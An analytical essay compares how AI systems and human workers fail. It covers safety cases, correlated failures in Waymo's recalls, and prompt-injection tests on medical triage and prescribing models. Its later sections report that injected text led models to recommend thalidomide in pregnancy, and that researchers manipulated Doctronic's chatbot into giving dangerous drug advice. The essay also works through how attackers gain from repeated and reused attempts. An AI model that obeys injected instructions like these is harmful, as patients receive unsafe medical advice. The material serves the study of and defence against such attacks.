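The case is also far from complete. The evidence for the new checks, including the share of planted changes they catch, is marked "to be gathered". The team therefore changed the decision the case had to support. RobotCorp's head of product development would now decide only whether to keep paying for the controls and tests that might later justify using the agent, not whether to use it. The exercise shows that a company can replace the comparison with claims it can test, but it doesn't yet provide evidence that an AI system would pass those tests.

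### Starting from the hazards

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how engineers in older industries would build such a case. They begin with the system and its setting, and list the hazards, or potential sources of harm. For each hazard, they estimate the risk, which combines the likelihood and severity of the harm. They remove the hazard if they can. Otherwise, they make the harm less likely or less severe, record what they did, and ask whoever is responsible for the system to accept or reject the remaining risk.

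In the insurance office, removing a hazard could mean letting the model approve claims but sending every proposed refusal to a clerk. The model could then no longer refuse a valid claim from a family whose house had burned down. A manager who started from the clerks' procedure would be unlikely to think of this, because clerks both approve and refuse claims. The office could treat other hazards as follows:

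| Hazard | Possible control | Evidence for the board |
|---|---|---|
| The software drops photographs from a file | Hold any claim with missing attachments | Tests on incomplete files |
| An update changes how the model reads a clause | Keep the old version until the new one passes | Test results for every version |
| The model misunderstands customers who write poor English | Send unclear letters to a clerk | Error rates for those customers |
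| The supervisor approves files without reading them properly | Plant known errors among the files | The share of planted errors caught |

The board could check each row without knowing whether the model resembles a clerk. For example, if the supervisor caught all of 60 planted errors, the board could use the rule of three to estimate that the supervisor misses less than 5% of errors like the planted ones.

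A list of hazards can also reveal dangers that an argument about scheming leaves out. The reviewers of DeepMind's case describe an engineer who lets a coding agent change the settings of a cloud service. The change passes the automated tests and a colleague approves it, but the new settings cause a widespread failure under normal variations in load. The agent makes a mistake without having any hidden goal, and the people around it give it too much access and don't check its work closely enough.

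### Evidence about the developer

Feakins and colleagues criticize most safety cases for advanced AI for being written after the model is finished, to show that testers found nothing dangerous. In aviation, by comparison, an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and crash-free tests are only part of the evidence. They argue that a safety case should begin when development does and continue until the system is retired.

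The reviewers of DeepMind's case similarly objected that good test scores do not show whether the developer will track each version, protect its tests from tampering, or give anybody the authority to stop a release. CrowdStrike's product had worked before the faulty update, so testing the earlier version would not have caught the fault. The insurance board could ask its supplier who approves updates and what happened after the last serious fault. It would ask much the same about the management of a human workforce, but describing its own clerks would not answer these questions about the supplier.

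Habli and colleagues at the University of York have combined these kinds of evidence in the BIG argument, short for balanced, integrated and grounded. They intend it for AI systems of any capability, including those built on the most advanced models. A balanced safety case considers safety alongside other ethical issues, an integrated one connects the social, ethical and technical parts of the argument, and a grounded one builds on established safety practice.

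The University of York's *The BIG Argument* combines three existing methods: one for ethics, one for an autonomous system in a complex environment, and one for the machine-learning component. For the insurance office, the ethical part could cover whether some customers bear more of the errors than others. The part about the environment could cover the model together with the supervisor, the software and the appeals staff. The machine-learning part could cover whether the developer trained and tested the model on suitable data.

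These methods may not extend easily to language models. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) applies the BIG argument to general-purpose AI in safety-critical work, such as conversational assistants in clinics. It warns that building these models can be more complex than established methods were designed to handle. An engineer can trace a brake failure to a part and a design decision, but usually can't trace a model's misreading of a clause to a particular choice in its training.

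### Cost and the standard for people

Supporters of the same-procedure argument can object that a separate safety argument takes a lot of work. One round of reviewing DeepMind's case took four person-months, not counting the work of writing the case or collecting its evidence. RobotCorp's team of four, with two more people in support, worked for 12 weeks and finished with a plan for gathering evidence. Faced with that much work, a small insurer might give up on a model that would have made fewer mistakes than its clerks.

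They can also call it a double standard. Nobody wrote a hazard analysis before the insurance office hired its clerks. Hospitals do not prove that a new doctor has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm in the next three months.

The objection about cost has a standard answer in British safety law, which requires companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". A company may stop when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An insurance office would therefore need a much shorter safety case than a nuclear plant.

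Delay is a cost too, and the office can estimate it. If the model would make 42 fewer serious errors a year than the clerks, waiting three months for a safety case would mean about ten more of them, or $1 million of harm at $100,000 each. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the work uncovers a fault that would have made the model decide a whole day's 1,000 claims wrongly. The expected saving is

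0.01 × 1,000 × $100,000 = $1 million.

On these figures, the benefit of waiting roughly equals the loss from delay, before counting the cost of the work. If such a fault were less likely, or the model were much better than the clerks, the board would do better to start sooner with a limited trial.

The charge of a double standard is only partly right. Safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and offshore platforms already have to cover what their human operators do, and RobotCorp had a safety case for code written by people before it considered using AI. In these industries, requiring a safety case for AI extends a requirement that already applies to human work. The charge is stronger for AI that does the work of insurance clerks and doctors, whose employers have relied on qualifications and supervision rather than safety cases.

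Even a company that never compares its AI with its staff has to decide how much risk to accept, and it cannot get that number from a list of hazards. Barrett and colleagues record as an unresolved doubt that nobody had derived RobotCorp's target of 1 in 10,000. For the insurance board, the obvious limit is the error rate that its regulator already accepts from the clerks. The board could adopt that limit and still require separate evidence that the model stays within it.

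## Whether AI errors come together: driverless cars

A model that makes no more mistakes in a year than the clerks do can still be less safe if it makes them all at once. How likely that is depends on how correlated its errors are.

Error correlation is the degree to which two decision-makers go wrong on the same cases, or two decisions by one model go wrong together. It is 0 if a mistake in one decision gives no information about the other, and 1 if the two decisions are always right or wrong together. One source is common-cause failure, in which several units fail because of a shared cause, such as a power cut that stops both lifts in a building. If one lift has a worn cable and the other a blown fuse, the failures are separate.

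Driverless cars provide good public evidence about such failures. Waymo runs thousands of cars on the same few versions of its software, and US law requires it to report safety defects to the federal government.

### How correlation changes a bad day

Suppose the insurance office decides N claims a day, and each decision is wrong with probability p, counting small errors. Suppose also that any two decisions have the same correlation r. Each decision contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the day's errors. Each decision also pairs with N − 1 others, and each pairing adds r × p(1 − p). The total is

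variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

If the office handles 1,000 claims a day with an error rate of 2%, it should expect 20 errors a day whatever the correlation between errors. The standard deviation of that daily count, however, depends heavily on the correlation.

| Correlation (r) | Expected errors a day | Standard deviation | A typical run of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4.4 | Usually between 11 and 29 errors |
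| 0.1 | 20 | 44 | Many days with hardly any, a few with more than 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 140 | None on 49 days out of 50, then 1,000 |

The formula multiplies r by N − 1, so a tiny correlation matters when one system makes many decisions. At 1,000 claims a day, a correlation of 0.001 nearly doubles the variance.

Correlation also makes a trial less informative. If r is 0.1, a trial of 250 claims estimates the error rate only as precisely as about ten independent claims would (250 ÷ (1 + 249 × 0.1)). In practice, r varies from one pair of claims to another, because errors cluster around a particular clause, storm or software update. The formula still shows why an office that knows only its average error rate can't tell how bad its worst day will be.

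### What a second checker is worth

Correlation between checkers affects the office differently. If two checkers each miss 2% of errors, the chance that both miss the same one is

p² + r × p(1 − p).

If the two checkers miss errors independently, both miss 0.04% of errors, or one in 2,500. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, both miss 1.02%, or about one in 98. The second checker then roughly halves the number of missed errors instead of cutting it by a factor of 50. The office's second signature on payments above $10,000 adds much less protection if the two signers tend to overlook the same things.

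Software engineers once hoped to get independent checks by having different people write the same program. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defense program from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. The programs were very reliable individually, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced, and eight versions failed together on two of those cases. The programmers had found the same parts of the problem hard even though they worked separately.

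Language models also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same design shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

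The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it is not a value of r. It is still a problem for an insurance company that buys a second model from another supplier to countersign the first one's payments. The two models' remaining mistakes may also be more alike the better the models are.

Separate copies of one model might also influence one another. If the insurance company tests its model on one file at a time, the trial measures how the model behaves alone, but in daily work copies might read one another's notes. One copy could approve a claim without opening the surveyor's report, and others could see the approval go through and do the same, just as clerks can copy one another's shortcuts. The trial would then have underestimated both the error rate and the correlation between the copies' errors.

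### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as California requires human drivers to do. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

The software may also ask a remote worker for confirmation before a car proceeds. Waymo introduced this check out of caution early in its deployment, and the check had worked during smaller outages. This time so many cars sent requests at once that the staff fell behind, and some cars held up streets that were already congested. Waymo paused its service and directed the cars to pull over so it could return them to their depots in waves.

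The cars followed the human rule for dark signals, and a reviewer who watched one car at one crossing might have found nothing wrong. But the cars relied on the same staff to answer their requests, whereas human drivers handle a dark signal without calling anyone.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 cars share a team that can answer 720 requests an hour. On a normal day, each car needs help once every two hours, so the team receives 500 requests an hour and keeps up. During a blackout, each car needs an answer after every 30 minutes of driving. At 720 requests an hour, the team takes about 83 minutes to answer every car once. Each car therefore drives for 30 minutes and then waits for about 53, so about 640 of the 1,000 cars are standing still at any moment, even if none of the requests is a mistake.

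In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggests that poor handling of the queue could have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have. Photographs showed Waymo cars blocking other Waymo cars. Clearing such a jam requires moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Smith also suggests that the situation would have been worse if the power cut had taken down all wireless communication, because the cars could not have reached the staff at all. One cause would then have disabled both the traffic lights and the check that Waymo had added to help with them.

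Waymo responded with updates that give every car information about power outages, so that the cars can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce the remote staff's workload, but it also makes the cars rely more on shared software and shared outage information. A mistake in either could affect many cars at once.

### The school-bus recall

The cars' shared weakness in the blackout was that they all relied on the same team of people. A few months earlier, Waymo had sent its whole fleet a software release that contained a fault.

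In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait while children cross. Waymo's cars often stopped or slowed as they should, but then drove on too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, explains why. The software included features that keep cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. These features did not cause the problem until Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After the release of August 20, 2025, the software could determine that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and drive the car past the bus to stop obstructing it.

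The filing covers 3,067 vehicles and estimates that 100% of them had the defect. Its chronology shows how a fault in one release develops:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the August 20 release broadly |
| September 22 | First known case, in which a car slows to 5 mph and then passes a bus |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such cases and find the cause |
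| October 30 | A safety committee decides to send out a special fix |
| November 5 to 17 | Waymo installs the fix on every affected car |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall |

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault, and no collisions. The regulator had opened its own investigation on October 17 after media reports. It estimated then that 2,000 vehicles had the software, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

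In Austin, Texas, the school district counted 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children travel to and from school. NHTSA then wrote to ask Waymo whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

This is a common-cause failure in the strict sense, because one change to the software put the same fault in every car. But the violations didn't all happen on one day, because the fault mattered only when a car met a stopped school bus, and cars meet buses at different times and places. A shared fault can therefore cause either a sudden disaster or a higher rate of ordinary-looking mistakes, which a company has to notice in its statistics.

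### Closed freeway lanes

On freeways, the errors did cluster. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles that could drive into construction zones at speed. One car passed ramp closure signs and entered a construction zone in Phoenix on April 11, 2026, and five did so on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Twelve of these 13 entries happened on two days.

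Two causes combined to produce the clusters. Road crews had closed certain lanes at those times, so many cars met the same cones. The cars also shared software that sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Human drivers passed the same closures, and some may have entered them too, but they don't all misread cones in the same way.

Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April cases and again after the May cases. It began installing new software on June 16, resumed freeway trips on June 25 and finished updating the fleet on June 29. The new software was better at recognizing construction zones and made the cars slow down when they might be in one.

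The problem returned in the fall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the new recall documents list eight cases of cars in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Waymo had updated its software on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to the federal filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these cases.

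California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". It cited three cars that had entered construction zones near Burlingame and another that had tried to get past a police cruiser slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record. Waymo soon withdrew from freeways across the country.

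On November 19, within days of the ban, Waymo filed two recalls. One covered closed lanes. The other covered intersections where a person directs traffic, because some cars had not stayed stopped when police signaled them to. Waymo had already deployed an update for the second fault but was still working on a permanent remedy for the first.

Rivers puts the size of the recalls at 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. The Machine Record cites a report of 3,871. That is the number in the summer's filing, so the report may have confused the two recalls.

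When traffic lights failed in San Francisco in December 2025, police officers had to direct traffic. In a blackout like that, the fault with hand signals, which cars normally encounter once in a while, could affect many of them within an hour. Floods can have a similar effect. Waymo recalled its cars in May 2026 because on faster roads they might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

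### People make the same mistakes too

Defenders of AI can point out that human errors are not independent either. When fifty clerks work from one manual, a badly written clause can mislead most of them. People also wrote the programs whose failures Knight and Leveson found to be correlated.

The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children in Austin on January 12, 2026. Four other vehicles drove past the bus while the car waited. The car sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. A vehicle behind it followed, bringing the total that passed the bus to six, only one of which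 was a Waymo.

So the office should compare the model's error correlation with the clerks', not with zero. The clerks' correlation is probably small but may not be negligible. Suppose each clerk's own mistakes have a correlation of 0.1, because a clerk who misreads a clause in the morning misreads it again in the afternoon. If different clerks err independently, the office's daily number of errors has a standard deviation of about 7.5. If the mistakes of different clerks also have a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation rises to about 16. If one model handles all 1,000 claims and its mistakes have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is 44. Mistakes shared between clerks therefore close part of the gap between the clerks and the model, but not most of it. These correlations are invented, and a company would have to measure its own.

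Correlation between errors is hard to measure because it depends on which claims are counted. Suppose 90% of claims are so easy that nobody gets them wrong, and two checkers each get 20% of the remaining claims wrong, independently of each other. Each checker is then wrong on 2% of all claims, and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.4%. That is ten times the 0.04% expected if their errors were independent across all claims. The correlation is about 0.18 across all claims but zero among the hard ones.

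Both figures are correct. An office that wants to know how many errors will get past both checkers needs the 0.18, since those errors will do harm whatever their cause. A researcher who wants to know whether two models share a hidden flaw should first allow for difficulty. Kim and colleagues' 60% has the same weakness, because if one wrong answer to a question is especially tempting, two people who get the question wrong may also choose that answer more than a third of the time. A company that cites correlated errors as a reason to prefer its clerks should show that two clerks agree less in their mistakes than two models do.

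### Whether uniform decisions are worse

The use of one algorithm by many decision-makers is called algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a field planted with a single crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically that firms choosing job applicants can make worse choices overall if they all adopt the same algorithm, even when it is more accurate than the method each firm used before.

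Suppose a million people each apply to ten insurers, and each insurer wrongly rejects 2% of them, for a total of 200,000 wrong rejections. If the insurers decide independently, about 183,000 people receive at least one wrong rejection, but practically nobody receives ten. If all ten insurers use the same model and it gives each person the same result every time, 20,000 people are wrongly rejected by all ten and can't get insurance at all.

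Whether the second outcome is worse is partly a moral question. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that arbitrary decisions aren't generally wrong just because they are arbitrary, but they object when one algorithm shuts the same people out of a wide range of opportunities. On their account, uniform decisions inside one office could be acceptable, but using the same model in every insurer's office would be a serious concern. A possible reply is that the ten insurers make the same number of wrong rejections either way, and that uniformity has benefits. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023), Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg modeled a job market and found that a shared algorithm gave more applicants their first choice of job, although firms hired less suitable people.

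Fairness is also an argument for uniformity. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes an insurance company whose claims adjusters assessed the same cases separately. The typical difference between two adjusters was 43%, far more than the company's executives had expected, so a customer's payment depended heavily on which adjuster handled the claim. Using a single model could remove that variation, but if the model undervalued a certain kind of claim, it would underpay everyone who made one.

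Consistent treatment also doesn't help families when the model wrongly refuses so many of them in one day that the appeals staff can't keep up.

### How much one fix repairs

Defenders of a shared model also argue that when a developer corrects it, every copy improves at once, whereas when one clerk learns from a mistake, 49 other clerks can still make it. Waymo, for example, updated all 3,067 cars within two weeks of finding the school-bus fault.

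The system that delivers corrections can also deliver a mistake to every car, as it did with the August release. Waymo installed both that release and the correction in stages, which limits the damage if someone notices a problem before the last stage. Nobody noticed the school-bus fault in time, because the first known case came only after the release was in wide use.

The repair also took eight weeks from the first known case to the end of the update. A delay that long would remove most of a single model's advantage in the insurance office. If a model misreads a clause affecting 2% of claims and the company corrects it as soon as the supervisor sees an error, it makes about 31 wrong decisions. Fifty clerks who misread the same clause make about 1,000, even if each is corrected as soon as the supervisor sees one of their errors. If correcting the model takes eight weeks, or 40 working days,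 it makes 800. If the first repair failed and the second took another eight weeks, the model would make 1,600, more than the clerks.

Waymo's first repair may not have been enough. On November 6, 2026, the regulator opened a recall query, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the remedy worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations the regulator had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said every affected car had the fix. The regulator will look for the causes of these later violations as part of the query.

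That doesn't prove the fix failed, because the period after it was much longer than the period before it. Suppose there were 40 violations in the two months before the fix and 60 in the nine school months after it. Most would have come after the fix, yet the monthly rate would have fallen from 20 to fewer than seven. If the fleet had also grown, the rate per car would have fallen even more. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the regulator is keeping the total confidential and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Without the total, nobody outside Waymo and the regulator can calculate the real rates.

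The January case in Austin suggests one reason violations might continue. The car had stopped, as the repaired software should make it do, and moved only after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. A software change reaches every car, but it fixes only the causes of passing school buses that engineers have diagnosed. Similarly, on freeways, Waymo updated the whole fleet in June, but cars were entering closed lanes again by October.

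Withdrawing the cars from freeways was a more dependable response because it works whatever the cause. Waymo could give that order to its entire fleet, which nobody could do with thousands of independent taxi drivers. The insurance company could similarly send every claim under a misread clause to a clerk on the day its supervisor found the error, provided it had kept enough clerks to decide 20 claims a day.

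## Whether text can change the decision: medical triage and prescribing

Waymo's cars met school buses and closed lanes by chance. But people can deliberately look for faults in a language model that answers messages from the public, because what they write can change how it behaves. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, since companies already offer models for triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care) and for renewing prescriptions.

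### How a message can act as an order

A nurse on a hospital's telephone line learns the triage rules from the hospital and hears about symptoms from callers. A caller can lie about symptoms, for instance by exaggerating a headache to get an earlier appointment. But if a caller says that chest pain no longer counts as urgent, the nurse knows that callers don't set the rules.

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the patient's message and any attached documents as one continuous stream of text. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train their models to give the official instructions priority. This training creates a strong tendency to follow those instructions but doesn't guarantee it, so a sentence in a patient's message can sometimes work like a new rule. Peter Garraghan, who founded the security firm Mindgard, argues in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s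 Rx Refill Bot* that language models have no inherent way to tell data from instructions.

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model should treat as data but follows as an instruction. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, which deals with health systems, distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which users try to get around a model's safeguards. The injected text may come from someone other than the patient, because it could be in a referral letter or on a web page that the model opens.

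Models can also react to wording that nobody meant as an instruction, such as a spelling mistake. These accidental effects need different tests and remedies.

| What the message contains | Example | Effect on a nurse | Effect on a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false fact | The patient denies having had an ulcer | May believe it | May believe it |
| Irrelevant wording | Slang, typos, a nervous tone | May react to it | May react to it |
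| An order | A line telling the reader to mark the case as routine | Knows the patient has no such authority | May obey it |

The nurses' safety record covers lies, because some callers have always lied. It contains almost no information about injection (the last row), so a hospital that cites the record in support of a model needs separate evidence about injection.

### Repeated attempts and reuse

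A low success rate gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. Suppose that 1% of attempts to manipulate a model succeed, independently of one another. The chance of at least one success in 200 tries is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

The same arithmetic applies to a person who lies to nurses 200 times, but nurses may recognize a voice they have heard many times that week. A model usually starts each conversation with no memory of the others, so someone has to build software that counts the attempts. If that software stops a user after five tries, the user's chance of succeeding falls to about 5%.

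A successful deception is also more useful against a model than against a nurse, because a text that fools the model may work on every copy of it, while a lie that fools one nurse may not fool the next.

How much an attacker gains from reusing a successful text depends on why 1% of attempts succeed. If the model's answers vary at random and every text has the same 1% chance each time, a text that has worked once is no better than any other, and using it 1,000 more times would produce about ten successes. If instead 1% of texts work almost every time, an attacker who finds one of them could succeed nearly 1,000 times with the same number of uses.

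To keep the chance of any success in 200 tries below 5%, the success rate would have to be below about one in 3,900. By the rule of three, a hospital would need about 11,700 failed attacks in a row to show that. Even then, the result would cover only attacks like the ones the hospital's testers tried. Attackers, unlike most customers filing insurance claims, choose their texts to expose a model's weaknesses, and they can learn from each failure.

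### Wording that should not matter

In 2025, researchers at MIT altered copies of thousands of patient notes without changing the medical facts. They added typos, extra spaces, slang or hesitant phrases, or changed wording that indicated the patient's gender. They then asked four AI models whether each patient should manage at home, visit a clinic or receive further care, such as a laboratory test.

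According to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, all nine kinds of alteration led the models to recommend 7 to 9% more often that patients manage their condition at home. Slang and dramatic language had the largest effect. The models also made about 7% more errors for women. The typos and extra spaces imitated patients with limited English or little experience with computers, so the extra risk would fall mostly on people who may already struggle to get care.

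*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, compared four models with 36 medical students on 800 versions of medical cases. Nobody saw two versions of the same case. The models' recommendations changed more than the students' when the researchers altered the patient's gender or writing style.

When the students read a case that an AI had rewritten as a summary, they recommended home care over 30% more often and tests or referrals about 20% less often, while the models' recommendations stayed roughly the same. The summaries may have left out important details or made the symptoms seem milder. A hospital that keeps its nurses but has an AI summarize patients' messages could therefore change the nurses' decisions without noticing.

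These results suggest that people and models have different weak points, so a procedure that protects against a nurse's mistakes may miss a model's. They don't show that today's models are more easily swayed than experienced nurses, because the models tested included GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, which are now several generations old, and the human readers were still in training.

Official-sounding language can also make a falsehood more persuasive. Live Science's *Rectal garlic insertion for immune support* describes a test in which models accepted false medical claims about 9% of the time when they were written in casual language and 46% of the time in clinical language. A nurse, too, has good reason to trust a discharge note more than a forum post. But one of the false notes recommended daily cold milk for a bleeding esophagus, which a nurse would probably question wherever it came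 from.

### ChatGPT Health and emergency triage

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Within days, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) tested it on 60 written cases for which three physicians had set the right level of urgency. Each case had 16 versions, which produced 960 responses in total. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting to care, and whether the message included a misleading remark, such as a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious.

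The remarks mattered only in borderline cases, where the physicians considered two levels of urgency acceptable. In these cases, ChatGPT Health's recommendation shifted in 3.3% of responses without a remark and 13.3% of responses with one. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted. Race, sex and trouble getting to care had no significant effect, though the study was too small to rule out an important effect.

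Adding normal laboratory results to one case had a more worrying effect. The case described a patient with suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis-line banner in all 16 responses when the message described only the patient's symptoms and history, but in none of 16 when it also included the laboratory results, although the patient was in just as much danger.

The study became widely known for a different figure, which is that ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient, recommending less urgent care than needed, in 33 of 64 emergency responses (52%). It told these patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. But the 52% is a poor estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general, because the 64 responses covered only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the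 33 errors. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in none of 128 responses.

The format of the question may also have affected the results. Ramaswamy and colleagues had ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters without asking the patient anything. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the basic version of each case to six other models in several formats. On the four emergency cases, the share of under-triaged responses depended heavily on the format:

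| How the patient wrote | How the model answered | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original structured message | One of four letters | 17% |
| Natural message | Its own words | 50% |
| Same natural message | One of four letters | 21% |

All the under-triaged free-text answers told the patient to get care the same day. The scale had no same-day level, so they counted as "24 to 48 hours". In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely.

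The format of a question is part of a model's procedure. If a hospital tests a model with multiple-choice questions and then lets patients chat with it, the test results may not apply to those chats.

### How accurate people are at triage

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with fewer missed emergencies. It used 112 invented psychiatric cases. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending care within 24 to 48 hours. They rated their confidence as high in all 23, so a hospital could not have used those ratings to find the mistakes. The other 763 errors were all in the cautious direction. Across all the cases, the chatbots under-triaged about 1.4% and over-triaged about 46%.

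Human workers also under-triage patients. *Safety of Triage Self-assessment Using a Symptom Assessment App for Walk-in Patients* lists earlier studies in which telephone triage staff, general practitioners and their assistants did so in about 11% to 20% of cases. Those rates are far higher than 1.4%, but the cases were different, and any system can reduce under-triage by sending nearly everyone to the hospital. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* gives under-triage rates of 2% to 17% for AI tools, and none of the studies it covers reported serious harm from them.

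*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compares nurses and models on the same children, using physicians' ratings as the standard. The nurses were right 53% of the time, ChatGPT 4o 76% and Grok 3 47%. A model can therefore be more or less accurate than the nurses it would replace, but a test with honest messages doesn't show what happens when someone writes a message to manipulate the result.

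### A controlled test of prompt injection

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) ran that kind of test in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulating conversations between patients and three small commercial models in 12 medical scenarios. Each model went through every scenario three times with injected text and three times without, for a total of 108 conversations of each kind.

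With the injected text, the models gave the unsafe or inappropriate recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations, compared with 4 of 108 without it. When the simulated patient asked for follow-up advice, the models still gave that recommendation in 75 of the 108.

The researchers then tried one of the most dangerous scenarios on three leading models as of October 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models recommended thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient with nausea in 14 of 15 runs with injected text and in none of the 15 runs without it.

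The 14 successes suggest that an attack can work repeatedly, even on models from different developers, which is when reusing it is most valuable to an attacker. They are weaker evidence of how often attacks would succeed in a clinic, because all 15 runs used a single scenario. Lee and colleagues also assumed that an attacker had already tampered with the patient's messages on their way to the model, and no clinician checked the advice. They did not test people, although it is hard to imagine a nurse recommending thalidomide in pregnancy because of a caller's message.

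### Mindgard's test of Doctronic

In March 2026, Mindgard published a test of a public chatbot made by Doctronic, the company whose AI Utah has approved to renew prescriptions. Mindgard's researchers got the chatbot to spread conspiracy theories about vaccines, triple a dose of the opioid OxyContin and recommend methamphetamine as a treatment, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*. Mindgard sells tools for testing the security of AI systems, so it benefits from publicity about such tests. It said it had reported the flaws to Doctronic in January, and that the company's support desk had closed the report twice while the flaws remained.

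Doctronic did not deny that its chatbot could produce such text. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told MedCity News that the Utah system was "structurally different from what was tested". It takes the drug from the patient's records and checks the dose against outside databases. The ban on controlled substances also rules out OxyContin. Garraghan replied that Mindgard could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed.

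The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concluded that the program's guardrails "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users", but someone who attempts a prompt injection isn't a typical user. Mindgard showed that determined people could make the public chatbot give dangerous advice, but not that they could obtain a dangerous prescription in Utah, where a physician still had to authorize every renewal at the time.

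### How often people are deceived

Defenders of AI can answer that people also follow deceptive messages. Phishing emails, for example, try to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten rounds of simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organization over eight months. SC Media UK's *Research* reports that 56% of the employees clicked on a malicious link at least once, more than a quarter at least twice, and nearly 10% three times or more. Having recently completed the annual security training made no significant difference, according to UC San Diego Today's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*.

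Those three shares add up to about 0.9, which is the minimum average number of clicks per employee. If everyone received all ten emails, employees fell for at least one in eleven on average. Any hospital would worry about a model that followed one malicious instruction in eleven, but hospitals already employ people who fall for malicious emails at about that rate.

An attacker can also reuse a phishing email by sending it to thousands of people. But if the email fools 9% of them, some of the other 91% may notice something wrong, and one report can be enough to warn everyone. If each recipient independently has a 10% chance of reporting the email, the chance that at least one of the first 30 reports it is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. With copies of a model, there is no such warning unless somebody sets up a way to detect the attack.

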